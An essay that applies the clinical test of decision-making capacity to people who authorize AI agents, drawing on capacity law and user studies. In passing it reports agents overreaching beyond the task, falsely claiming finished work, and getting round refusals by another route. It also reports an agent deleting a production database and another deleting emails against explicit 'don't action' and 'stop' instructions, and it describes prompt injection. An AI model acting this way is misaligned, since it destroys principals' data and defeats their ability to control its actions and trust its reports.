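# Decision-making capacity and the authorization of AI agents

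## The clinical test of capacity and why it is applied to AI

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make one particular decision well enough that other people should respect it. Doctors and judges assess it when someone doubts whether a patient who accepts or refuses treatment is able to make that choice. They usually look at four abilities: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that those facts apply to oneself, reasoning with them, and expressing a choice. It makes sense to look at the same abilities in a person who lets an AI system act for them, such as a private user handing over savings, an executive handing over purchasing, or an official handing over benefit claims.

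Some writers reserve "competence" for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's opinion. The psychiatrist Appelbaum (2007) uses the two words interchangeably in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment* because neither doctors nor lawyers stick to the distinction.

### Informed consent

Capacity matters in medicine because of informed consent, the rule that a doctor needs a patient's valid agreement before treating them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the rule arose in the second half of the twentieth century in response to doctors and researchers who made decisions on their patients' behalf. Many health professionals now think of it as a checklist: the patient must have capacity, the doctor must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it and choose voluntarily, without coercion.

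Under Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996*, disclosure must cover the nature of the treatment, its expected benefits, its material risks and side effects, the alternatives, and the likely consequences of not having it. The patient must receive the information about these matters that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would need to decide, as well as answers to any further questions.

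Understanding is both a condition of its own and one of the abilities that make up capacity. The condition concerns what a patient actually understood, while the ability concerns what she could understand if given a decent explanation. A patient whose surgeon explained the risks unclearly may understand very little despite having full capacity.

When disclosure, understanding or voluntariness is missing, the remedy is to tell the patient more, explain it again or remove a relative who is bullying her, and she still makes the decision. When capacity is missing, the decision passes to somebody else, usually a family member, who can accept a treatment that the patient is refusing. Capacity therefore determines whose choice counts. The underlying abilities come in degrees, but the judgment has to be yes or no, because either the patient or someone else must have the authority to decide about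 a treatment such as an amputation. Mistakes in both directions are serious, since a capable person judged incapable loses control of her own life, and an incapable person judged capable is exposed to a decision she was never able to make.

### Where the four abilities come from

Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977), in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, found five tests in use: whether the patient expressed a choice, whether its outcome was "reasonable", whether it rested on "rational" reasons, whether the patient was able to understand, and whether the patient actually understood. They also found, worryingly, that people stressed or played down different elements depending on the circumstances of the case. Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso built on this work in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), which gave the list that became standard: communicating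 a choice, understanding relevant information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and manipulating information rationally.

The list of four abilities drops the "reasonable outcome" test and adds appreciation, which is not among the five. In *Constructing Competence*, Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (2006) defend dropping the outcome test, arguing that "reasonable" ends up meaning whatever most patients would choose, which biases the test against anyone with an unpopular preference. They also reviewed American cases and statutes and argue that all four abilities were already in the law. Courts combined them differently, however, always requiring some form of understanding but seldom requiring reasoning.

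Understanding means grasping the facts relevant to the decision. A doctor checks it by asking the patient to explain in her own words what is wrong, what the treatment would do and what the alternatives are.

Appreciation is recognizing that those facts apply to one's own situation and seeing what they imply for it. Berg and colleagues give the example of a patient who refuses treatment because she thinks the massive discoloration of her leg is dirt. Such a patient might understand everything the doctor tells her about internal injuries and still not believe that she has one.

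Reasoning is comparing the options and their consequences in light of one's own values. Berg and colleagues set a low standard for reasoning, since they allow the patient to start from any premise, even a false one, as long as the conclusion follows from it.

Expressing a choice means communicating a decision and keeping to it long enough for someone to carry it out. A patient in a coma fails this requirement, and so does one who changes her mind so often that treatment cannot begin.

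Clinicians who want a more formal assessment can use *The MacCAT-T*, a structured interview that covers the four abilities and takes an experienced examiner about 20 minutes. It produces a score for each ability, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the patient has capacity, based on the scores and everything else about the patient.

Appelbaum would take the decision away only from patients at the very bottom of the performance curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a constraint on any theory of capacity. A theory must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time, and one that doesn't is wrong for that reason alone. The same constraint applies to AI. If almost nobody understood what an agent would do, a capacity test that therefore disqualified almost everybody would be faulty by medicine's own standards.

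### The working rules

The law presumes that adults have capacity, and anyone who doubts it must show otherwise. In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. In Ontario, a doctor may rely on the presumption unless there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient is incapable. The presumption protects patients from officious doctors, but it also lets many cases of incapacity go unnoticed. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, of whom as many as 48% may have lacked the capacity to consent to treatment. Their clinical team had identified only about a quarter of that group.

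Assessors judge capacity one decision at a time. A person may be able to decide about one treatment but not another, and may lack capacity in the morning but have it by the evening, once a sedative has worn off. General tests of mental sharpness are therefore no longer well regarded as tests of capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the mini-mental state examination, in which the patient counts back from 100 in sevens. It measures disorientation fairly well but is a poor guide to whether someone can decide about surgery. By the same rule, "can this person be trusted with AI agents?" is too broad a question. Someone might well have the capacity to let an agent book a holiday but not to let the same agent run a pension fund. The second decision requires understanding more facts, and on the disputed "sliding scale" view the higher risk itself calls for more ability.

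An unwise choice does not prove incapacity. Berg and colleagues discuss *Lane v. Candura*, in which a Massachusetts appeals court upheld a woman's right to refuse the amputation of a gangrenous leg. Her accurate belief that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery was enough to show capacity. The usual view is that an assessor should evaluate how a person reached a decision, not whether the decision is wise.

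The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Culver and Gert's objection to assessing capacity without judging the choice itself. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it helped her in the past and nothing else has worked this time. Her reasoning is consistent with what she now cares about most, but they would still call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. Many theorists reject this proposal because it would let the majority overrule people with unusual values, and clinicians have largely agreed with them. Their view has an uncomfortable consequence for AI agents. If an executive gives an agent sweeping powers that all her colleagues think reckless, the recklessness alone does not prove that she lacked the capacity to make that decision.

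### Two statutory tests

Ontario's statute has a test with two limbs. The Act for England and Wales has four, and a person who fails any one of them is unable to make the decision. Set against the clinical abilities, they line up roughly like this:

| Clinical ability | Ontario | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Able to understand the information relevant to the decision | Able to understand the relevant information, and to retain it, if only for a short period |
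| Appreciation | Able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or of no decision | No separate limb; reasonably foreseeable consequences are part of the relevant information |
| Reasoning | No separate limb | Able to use or weigh the information in making the decision |
| Expressing a choice | No separate limb | Able to communicate the decision by any means |

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe the English test as "functional", meaning it assesses the process of deciding. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the inability result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the mind or brain.

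The main difference between the two tests is in how they treat appreciation. In England and Wales, an assessor has to consider it under "understand" or "use or weigh". Berg and colleagues object to that sort of merger in the Law Commission's 1995 reform proposals, citing a Minnesota patient with schizophrenia. He might understand all the relevant information and be able to process it rationally, but refuse treatment because he believes that his brain has been "blackened" and that he is not mentally ill. One can argue that he has failed to use the information, but Ontario's second limb covers his case more directly.

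But that part of the test has not been easy to apply. The Supreme Court of Canada had to interpret it in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). In *Ohenhen v. Klukach* (2025), before the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, a man whom a doctor had found incapable of refusing antipsychotic medication argued that the province's review board had misinterpreted the same words.

Both statutes cover only the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision. Those include most of what could matter to a patient considering a hip replacement. But when someone authorizes an AI system that will take thousands of steps over a year, much of what matters may be impossible for anyone to foresee, so a person could pass either test with little idea of where the decision will lead.

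### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions on behalf of somebody, called the principal. The principal authorizes the agent by giving it authority to decide or act. A chatbot that suggests a cheaper supplier leaves the decision to the firm's owner. An agent with instructions to cut costs and access to the firm's accounts may pick the supplier, cancel the old contract, sign the new one, and then change next month's orders based on the results. The owner's only decision was to give the agent those instructions and that access at the start.

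Medicine has a rough counterpart to the open-ended authorization of an AI agent. In Ontario, a doctor can obtain consent to a whole plan of treatment, including treatment for problems the patient is likely to develop later, and can presume that the consent covers adjustments along the way. The doctor must ask again if the nature, benefits or risks of the changed treatment are no longer close to those of the original. An open-ended authorization may not require the agent to ask again, in which case much more depends on whether the principal could assess the authorization at the outset.

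Intent alignment, the property of an AI system that tries to do what its principal wants, doesn't ensure that the principal understands what she is authorizing. A fully intent-aligned agent, with no deceit and no agenda of its own, will carry out what she authorized even if she had no real grasp of it. Similarly, patients have to give valid consent even when their surgeon is honest and skillful, because a surgeon's good intentions don't settle whether the patient was able to decide on the operation.

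An agent that tried to do what its principal wanted would presumably ask questions and point out risks. This would help most when the principal knows what she wants but has worded it badly. It would help much less when she has never formed a view on the trade-off, or accepts a warning she cannot understand, because she then has no informed wish for the agent to follow. Alignment alone therefore does not protect a principal from an authorization she was unable to assess.

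*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such handovers together could lead humanity to lose its influence, even if no AI system seizes power. In this account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. Once AI supplies the labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did, and losses of influence in one area lead to losses in others, as when economic power is used to secure rules that favor more automation. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent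 this. The argument is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the overall effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also applies when the people delegating have capacity. A manager may understand what she is giving up and delegate anyway because her competitors have. A capacity test could at most identify the handovers that the person in charge was unable to judge.

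As of October 2026, there appears to be no assessment instrument, court judgment or published paper that applies the four-ability test to the authorization of AI agents, though something obscure may exist. Claims about the capacity of principals therefore rest mostly on analogy with patients. The analogy holds up well in that both have to decide about something other people understand far better. It is weaker on consequences, because a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, whereas an official who authorizes an agent to process benefit claims puts strangers at risk. Respect for autonomy, the main reason for leaving capable patients alone, does not cover risks to other people. The analogy is also weak on who checks capacity. In Ontario, a health practitioner must form an opinion on whether the patient is capable before giving a treatment, but a person who switches on an AI agent may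 well do it alone, with nobody present who is responsible for judging their capacity.

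## Understanding: what a principal needs to know about an AI agent

An assessor has to know which facts are relevant to a decision before she can test whether someone understands them. Otherwise she could always find something the person had missed. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 calls these facts "the information relevant to the decision", and English judges have said what they include for many common decisions, such as where to live, whom to see and whether to have sex. The *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026) from 39 Essex Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, brings these rulings together for social workers and clinicians. It also covers facts that judges have called irrelevant, which are just as useful to an assessor. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Relevant information for different categories of decision*, confusion about what is relevant is one of the most common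 sources of unnecessary complexity in thinking about capacity.

### How English courts fix the relevant information

Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a court assessing capacity must first state exactly what the decision is. It then identifies the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way, the other way, or not at all. After that, it asks whether the person can understand the information and use or weigh it.

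How a decision is described can determine whether a person has the capacity to make it. JB, an autistic man, wanted to have sex with women. According to 39 Essex Chambers' summary of the case, on the expert evidence he could not understand or weigh the other person's need to consent. The first judge asked whether he could *consent to* sex, and held that he did not need to understand the other person's consent. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to *engage in* sex, since he would be the one initiating it. That made the other person's consent relevant, and the Supreme Court agreed. An assessor would face a similar choice with AI agents. Asking whether a principal can approve what the agent proposes is narrower than asking whether she can set the agent going, because the second question includes what the agent might do to people she has never met.

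Capacity can also depend on how specific the decision is. JB's wish concerned any woman, so the court had to assess him in general terms. But the Supreme Court said that a court could assess a person's capacity for sex with one particular partner, for example where one member of a long-standing couple develops dementia. With help, someone might understand how one potential partner would respond, even if he could never understand the varied responses of many hypothetical ones. If the same holds for AI agents, someone who can't understand what it means to let an agent "manage my money" might well understand what it means to let it pay one electricity bill.

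The closest model for a list of what a principal needs to know about an AI agent is the list Mr Justice Cobb drew up for internet and social media use in *Re A* (2019). A was a 21-year-old man, and The Transparency Project reports that his carers became concerned after he shared intimate photographs with other men online. He also searched compulsively for pornography, and could not read or understand the warnings about content and safety. Cobb treated internet use as a separate decision from care or contact. According to Garden Court Chambers' summary, including it in those decisions would have taken away too much autonomy in an area that is extremely important to disabled people.

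Under *Re A*, a person must be able to understand that:

- what they share may spread to strangers without their knowing or being able to stop it
- privacy and location settings can limit this on some sites
- rude or offensive material may upset people
- people they meet online may not be who they say they are
- some of those people may want to exploit or harm them
- looking at or sharing extremely rude or offensive material may get them into trouble with the police.

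Cobb found that A lacked capacity on this test. In his notes to the list, he explained that a person doesn't need to know how privacy settings work, only that they exist, and must be able to decide, with support, whether to use them. He also heard argument about whether to include the risk of psychological harm, such as addiction or distorted views of relationships, and left it out because many capable users never think about that risk or don't care about it.

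In *B v A Local Authority* (2019), which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and ‘silos’* quotes, the Court of Appeal said that such lists are guidance, which assessors should expand, contract or otherwise adapt to the facts of the case. It added that the assessment is "not a general knowledge test", so a person who first hears the facts from the assessor can still pass.

### An illustrative list for AI agents

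The list below is only an illustration of what a person might need to understand before authorizing an AI agent. It follows the plain style of *Re A* and has no legal standing.

1. The agent decides for itself how to do what you ask, and it may do things that you allowed but did not want.
2. It can use every account and file you connect it to, and some of your information may go to other companies.
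3. You may be unable to undo some of what it does, such as sending a message or paying a stranger.
4. Its actions can harm other people, including people who never agreed to deal with it.
5. It makes mistakes, it may report work that it has not done, and other people can trick it.
6. You can limit it, stop it and take back its access, but it may have done a lot by then.

A principal needs to know that the agent chooses its own steps because she can't approve them all in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that there are too many possible actions and that new sub-goals come up during the work. An agent can also overreach, or go beyond what the principal asked for, without breaking any rule she set. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had given an agent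 access to a workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Approval prompts don't reliably catch overreach later, since people in an experiment by Yan explicitly approved most of it themselves.

A principal needs to know what an agent can access, because access limits how much damage the agent can do. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which holds a business's live data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an over-broad configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task. They also note that permissions tend to grow, because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access and nothing narrows it again. A principal who thinks only about the task will miss this risk, but it is easy to explain that an agent can damage anything it has permission to change, even if the task doesn't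 require that permission.

Irreversible actions are worth asking about because they turn a mistake into a lasting loss. The official code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act, which the Supreme Court quotes in *JB*, says that understanding is even more important when a decision could have serious or grave consequences.

*JB* also supports including effects on other people. JB's lawyers argued that the Act exists to protect the person under assessment and that protecting the public is for the criminal law. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that foreseeable consequences for others are part of the relevant information. These consequences matter most for someone like the official with the benefit claims.

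The warning about mistakes and tricks corresponds to Cobb's warning about people who lie online. Agents are open to "prompt injection", in which someone plants text in a web page or document and the agent treats it as an instruction. A user can unknowingly make this easier, as in Wang and colleagues' example of telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which also authorizes any instructions an attacker has put there. Agents can also falsely report that they have completed work, which can hide all the other failures from a principal who reads only the agent's summary.

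A principal needs to know how to stop an agent. In *B v A Local Authority*, the Court of Appeal held that a person must understand that condoms reduce the risk of infection, because the only practical purpose of knowing about the risk is to know how to reduce it. Similarly, knowing that an agent can empty a bank account is of little use to someone who doesn't know that she can cap its spending or disconnect it. She also needs to know the limits of these controls. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from a workshop of 30 experts that an agent may act faster than a person could review its actions. Refusing one action also may not rule out the agent's general approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee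 couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

The list leaves out how language models work. Cobb didn't ask A to understand the mechanics of privacy settings. Technical knowledge also seems to help less than one might expect. Another interviewee understood the basic principles of machine learning but did not know what the coding tool was doing "under the hood".

### What software practitioners understand

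Salerno and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how much of such a list people who use agents at work would understand. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed another 115 practitioners recruited more broadly, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. All participants had experience with AI agents. They were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most.

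In the survey, 73.0% of respondents rated their understanding of what agents do as full, 24.3% as partial and 0.9% as nonexistent, while the rest were unsure. In the interviews, almost half described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the survey offered fixed answers while the interviews were open-ended, and they note that people usually overrate their own understanding. The survey shows signs of this, since it's hard to fully understand a system that is only partly transparent, and only 27.1% of respondents considered agents transparent. Another 62.6% considered them partly or conditionally transparent, and the same percentage expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. Perhaps many respondents meant that they understood the code the agent produced.

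That reading fits the interviews, in which people mostly understood what they could observe. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Some were less sure how tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use data or decide what to do and when to ask for permission. One wondered where the company's code was going and whether someone would train a model on it. Another could not tell what the "sub-agents" (additional agents that a main agent assigns to parts of a task) were doing.

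Practitioners fill these gaps by checking the agent's work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% read its logs or its displayed reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. This is sensible, but they gain much of their understanding during or after the task, whereas a principal has to decide on the authorization beforehand. One interviewee approved an action that turned out differently than they expected.

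None of this shows that practitioners lack capacity, because the survey measured what people thought they knew, not what they were able to understand. An interviewee who says she can't see what the sub-agents are doing has understood something important about the agent. Cobb's list has a similar item: A had to understand that his pictures could spread *without his knowing*. The illustrative list should therefore probably also include "Some of what it does will be out of your sight." Most practitioners could presumably understand that, even if no one could tell them exactly what the agent was doing.

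Other items are harder to satisfy because the facts are hard to get. In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. If a product doesn't disclose this, a user's failure to understand it is due to the explanation, not the user's abilities. The study includes little about whether practitioners consider the effects on other people, so it can't be used to test that item.

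### Why the gaps matter more for lay users

A practitioner who understands only what she can observe can still read a log, compare two versions of a file and run the code in a test environment. She may also have protections that don't depend on understanding. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. A retiree who connects an agent to her email and bank account has probably set up none of these protections. The agent works on her real accounts from the start, and she may see only a message saying that it has finished.

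Existing products leave much of the protection to the user. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that every one relied on people to approve actions, set access limits or write rules. Formal rule languages are too difficult for ordinary users. Rules in plain English are easier to write, but the agent has to interpret them, so they may fail when the agent does.

Lay users can check a hotel booking more easily than practitioners can check 2,000 lines of code, and many will ask for simpler things. But they can't tell from a correct booking where the agent sent a passport number, and even practitioners found that sort of background activity unclear. Salerno and colleagues studied no lay users, so the claim that lay users understand less is an inference. It is fairly safe for logs and permissions but much less safe for everyday tasks.

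Executives and officials may be in a similar position to lay users despite having expert staff, because those experts can help only if they can get at the facts. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened several steps earlier, and that another company may hold the logs.

### How much detail is enough

Each item added to the list of what a person must understand gives them another way to fail. JB's lawyers made this objection, arguing that the information was "too extensive and nebulous" and that the Court of Appeal was setting people like him up to fail. According to 39 Essex Chambers' summary, the Supreme Court answered that JB did not need to know how a criminal court decides whether someone consented, only that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact do so throughout.

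The Supreme Court also put a practical limit on the foreseeable consequences a person must consider. An assessor may not expect someone whose capacity is in doubt to envisage more consequences than people of full capacity do, or to analyze them in a more refined way. Under this limit, a principal would not need to understand an AI agent's error rates, its model versions or the contract terms of every company that handles the data. Most ordinary adults would also pass, as they must under any credible test of capacity.

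The bar for understanding can also be set too low, because almost anyone will agree that "it makes mistakes". In *B v A Local Authority* the Court of Appeal said that a vague awareness that sex may cause some kind of ill health is not enough if the person has a wholly misguided idea of how. By that standard, someone who thinks that the worst an agent can do is crash has not understood that it makes mistakes. She would need to understand that it might pay the wrong person, but she would not need to know why that happens.

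The harder problem is that the *JB* limit depends on what people of full capacity ordinarily think about, and for AI agents there is little settled practice to consult. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. If assessors took the habits of those who skim or approve by default as the standard, a principal would need to know very little.

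The English rulings are hard to reconcile on whether a person must understand risks that capable people often disregard. Cobb dropped the risk of psychological harm partly because capable users are indifferent to it. The Court of Appeal kept condoms on the list although many capable people have unprotected sex, because people who understand a risk and ignore it are merely being unwise. The Court of Appeal's approach seems better for AI agents, because most of the risks on the illustrative list come with a simple precaution, such as a spending cap or a spare copy of the files, and a person who can't understand the risk has no reason to take the precaution. More diffuse risks could be left to public education. For example, Salerno and colleagues cite research in which students who used coding agents understood their code less well, but it would be harsh to find someone incapable of authorizing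 an agent because she couldn't follow that concern.

How long the list should be depends on the authorization. If an agent can spend up to $200 on a refundable hotel room and has no access to email, an assessor could cover access, reversibility and how to stop the agent in a couple of minutes. If it runs a company's purchasing, she would also have to cover which suppliers could lose their contracts, how much money the agent can commit, and who can shut it down at night.

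## Appreciation: whether users, executives and officials see what the handover means for them

A person can learn every relevant fact and still think that none of it concerns her. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, describe a man in a severe manic episode who refused lithium. He could list its side effects and knew that it treated mania, but he insisted that he wasn't manic, that nothing was wrong with him and that lithium had never helped him. He had actually responded to it quickly in several earlier episodes, and had once thanked his doctor for obtaining the guardianship that made the treatment possible.

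This man would probably do well on a test of understanding, but he lacks appreciation because he doesn't accept that the facts apply to him. Similarly, an AI user might know that agents sometimes delete files but be sure that hers won't.

An assessor who asks only about facts will miss this problem. In another of Gutheil and Bursztajn's cases, a college-educated man with paranoid schizophrenia explained the drawbacks of his medication so clearly that a court-appointed investigator thought him fully competent. When his doctor asked about more than the drug, the man told her that it was a secret poison given to him on the Mafia's orders. Gutheil and Bursztajn wrote to help clinicians prove incompetence in court, so their cases come from one side of the argument, but their point about the questioning is hard to dispute.

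Appelbaum suggests asking patients what they believe is wrong with them, what they think the treatment will do, what makes them think so, and what they expect to happen without it. These questions are easy to adapt for people authorizing an AI agent, who could be asked "What could this agent do to your files?" and "What makes you think so?"

People also reveal their beliefs through their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a confused elderly woman who could repeat her surgeons' view that her feet were gangrenous and that she might die without an amputation, but who talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. Similarly, a user might acknowledge that her agent could delete her photographs, but then cancel her backup service because she now has the agent.

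### How much a person has to believe

On the least demanding standard, a person appreciates a fact if she believes that it applies to her. Even this standard allows some disbelief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Christian Scientist who rejects a doctor's advice because he thinks that only prayer can heal. Clinicians have to distinguish him from a patient who has lost touch with reality, although neither believes the doctor. Appelbaum's account supports this distinction, since he lists delusions and pathological levels of distortion or denial as the most common causes of failure to appreciate.

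It is harder to tell disagreement from a failure of appreciation when the decision concerns AI. Many sensible people think warnings about agents are exaggerated, and a shop owner who shares their view is disagreeing with the warnings. If an assessor counted that as a failure, the test would mostly measure whether people agreed with the assessor. An owner who accepts the warnings for everyone else but makes an exception for herself is in a weaker position, because a general opinion about technology doesn't explain the exception.

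The philosophers Buchanan and Brock, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ask for much more than belief. They want the person to appreciate what it would be like, and "feel" like, to live with each outcome. The encyclopedia objects that there is no easy way to tell whether someone has done this, and that most people are poor at predicting their own feelings, so the standard would disqualify too many of them. The same objections apply to a test that required a principal to imagine vividly how she would feel after losing ten years of email.

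Baruth and Lapid (2017), in *Influence of Psychiatric Symptoms on Decisional Capacity in Treatment Refusal*, include a person's values in appreciation. They discuss a widow with breast cancer who refuses further treatment and says that she understands what is at stake. They think her understanding may be simple to establish, but that it is harder to tell whether she can identify her own values while she is grieving. On this reading, a principal could believe that her agent might send her sister a tactless message and still lack appreciation, because she hadn't connected that possibility with how much the relationship matters to her. That seems to be a real failure of appreciation. But an assessor who looks for it has to decide what the principal values, and might easily substitute the assessor's own priorities. The least demanding standard is safer for this reason, and it is also closest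 to what researchers have measured.

### How often patients fail

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 75 people with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with ischemic heart disease soon after their admission to hospital in three American cities. They matched each patient with someone from the community who had none of these conditions and was similar in age, gender, race, education and occupation.

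Their test of appreciation had two parts, each scored from 0 to 6. In the first, patients said how far they agreed with statements about their disorder, and they lost points only for denying previously documented symptoms. The second asked whether treatment might help. Patients scored low only if they held rigidly to the belief that it could not, even after the interviewer posed hypothetical questions designed to remove their reason for it.

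| Share of patients | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tended not to acknowledge the disorder (3 or below) | 34.7% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Tended not to acknowledge that treatment could help (3 or below) | 13.0% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| "Impaired" appreciation on a stricter cutoff | 22.6% | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Under the stricter cutoff, patients failed only if they scored 0 on the first part or 2 or below on the second. Most patients in every group passed, including more than three-quarters of those with schizophrenia. The reasons for failure differed by illness. Patients with schizophrenia who dismissed treatment most often believed that someone meant it to harm them, while depressed patients most often thought they were "too sick" for anything to help.

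Scores on appreciation were only weakly related to scores on understanding or reasoning. About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on each of the three tests, but only 48.1% did adequately on all three. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, a companion paper on the same groups, found that each test classified different patients as impaired. A good score on a quiz about how agents work would therefore be poor evidence that a principal appreciates what her own agent might do.

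Grisso and Appelbaum's figures probably understate the problem among patients, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed ones out of the study. Grisso and Appelbaum also warn that a low score is not a finding of incompetence. For AI, the bigger limitation is that the people from the community never took the appreciation test, because they had no disorder to acknowledge. The study therefore has no failure rate for healthy people, whom an AI version of the test would mostly assess. The closest substitute is the rate for the heart patients.

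*Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, partly fills the gap because its control groups did answer appreciation questions, though these were about joining a trial. With standard consent procedures, people with schizophrenia averaged 3.98 points and the controls 5.36. With enhanced procedures, the averages were 5.03 and 5.61. These averages don't show how many controls failed. The two sets of figures also come from different studies, so the enhanced procedures may not be the reason the scores were higher.

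### The principal who thinks her agent is different

The lithium patient denied an illness he already had, so he was wrong. A principal who says her agent won't delete her files is making a prediction that may well come true. Whether her confidence is reasonable depends heavily on how long the handover lasts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wrongly deletes something in one task out of 500, that the risk is the same and independent each time, and that its owner gives it ten tasks a day. If she believes it won't wrongly delete anything, she has a 99.8% chance of being right about a single task. But the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%, over a 30-day month, and 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵⁰, or more than 99.9%, over a year. An assessor therefore has to ask about the whole period that the authorization covers, since her belief is almost certainly false over a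 year even though it is reasonable for one task.

In practice, some setups fail far more often than others, so a principal may have good reason to think hers is safer. "I never gave it permission to delete anything" is an excellent answer if it is true. "It has worked for a month" is weak evidence, and someone who relies on it may change her mind when she learns how little a month of use can show about rare failures. "It knows how much those files mean to me" is more worrying, especially if she keeps saying it after learning that the same product has deleted files that other people cared about just as much.

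Grisso and Appelbaum's hypothetical questions would help tell these principals apart. If a principal says her agent is safe because it is the newest version, the assessor can ask what she would think if the newest version had deleted someone's files last week. A principal who says she would want a backup recognizes that the risk applies to her. One who says it would make no difference, and can't explain why, is closer to the patients who scored low.

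An AI version of the test should also keep the rule about documented symptoms, because it protects people from failing just because they doubt the assessor. If a principal's agent has never done anything wrong and nobody has checked what it has access to, she may be naive to trust it, but she isn't denying any documented fact.

Gutheil and Bursztajn describe a depressed man who made the opposite mistake. He understood that electroconvulsive therapy succeeds in 90% of cases, but he was certain he would be among the other 10%. He also expected every side effect, because he thought he deserved them. Like the overconfident principal, he accepted the general rate but did not apply it to himself. However, his certainty came from an illness, while hers may be ordinary optimism, and this matters because the Mental Capacity Act requires an impairment.

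### Students and a safety researcher

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed people's first encounter with an agent that can act independently. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, change files and run commands. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. The tasks were to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

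Trust was 3.10 for the email task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks, and the wish for the agent to ask first was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action because they would not have authorized it, even if the agent did it well.

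This description doesn't quite fit, because the task was to draft *and send* the email. The agent did what the students asked, so sending it was not overreach. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still wanted a check, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Some of the unhappiness may also have been about the writing, since the email had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70. The planning task is a better example of overreach. The agent saved a schedule to the student's folder without mentioning it, and eight students were surprised to find it there.

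This regret does not show a failure of appreciation. Before the session, 15 of the 20 students had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, so most of them knew the general risk. Once the email had been sent, they readily saw what it could mean for them. They seem not to have foreseen how they would feel about it, but only the standard that most people fail requires that. The students also never decided whether to delegate. The researchers chose the tasks, filled the folders with invented documents and provided a test email account, so the study cannot show what the students would have appreciated when handing over their own accounts.

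In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she messaged it to stop. It trashed or archived hundreds of emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

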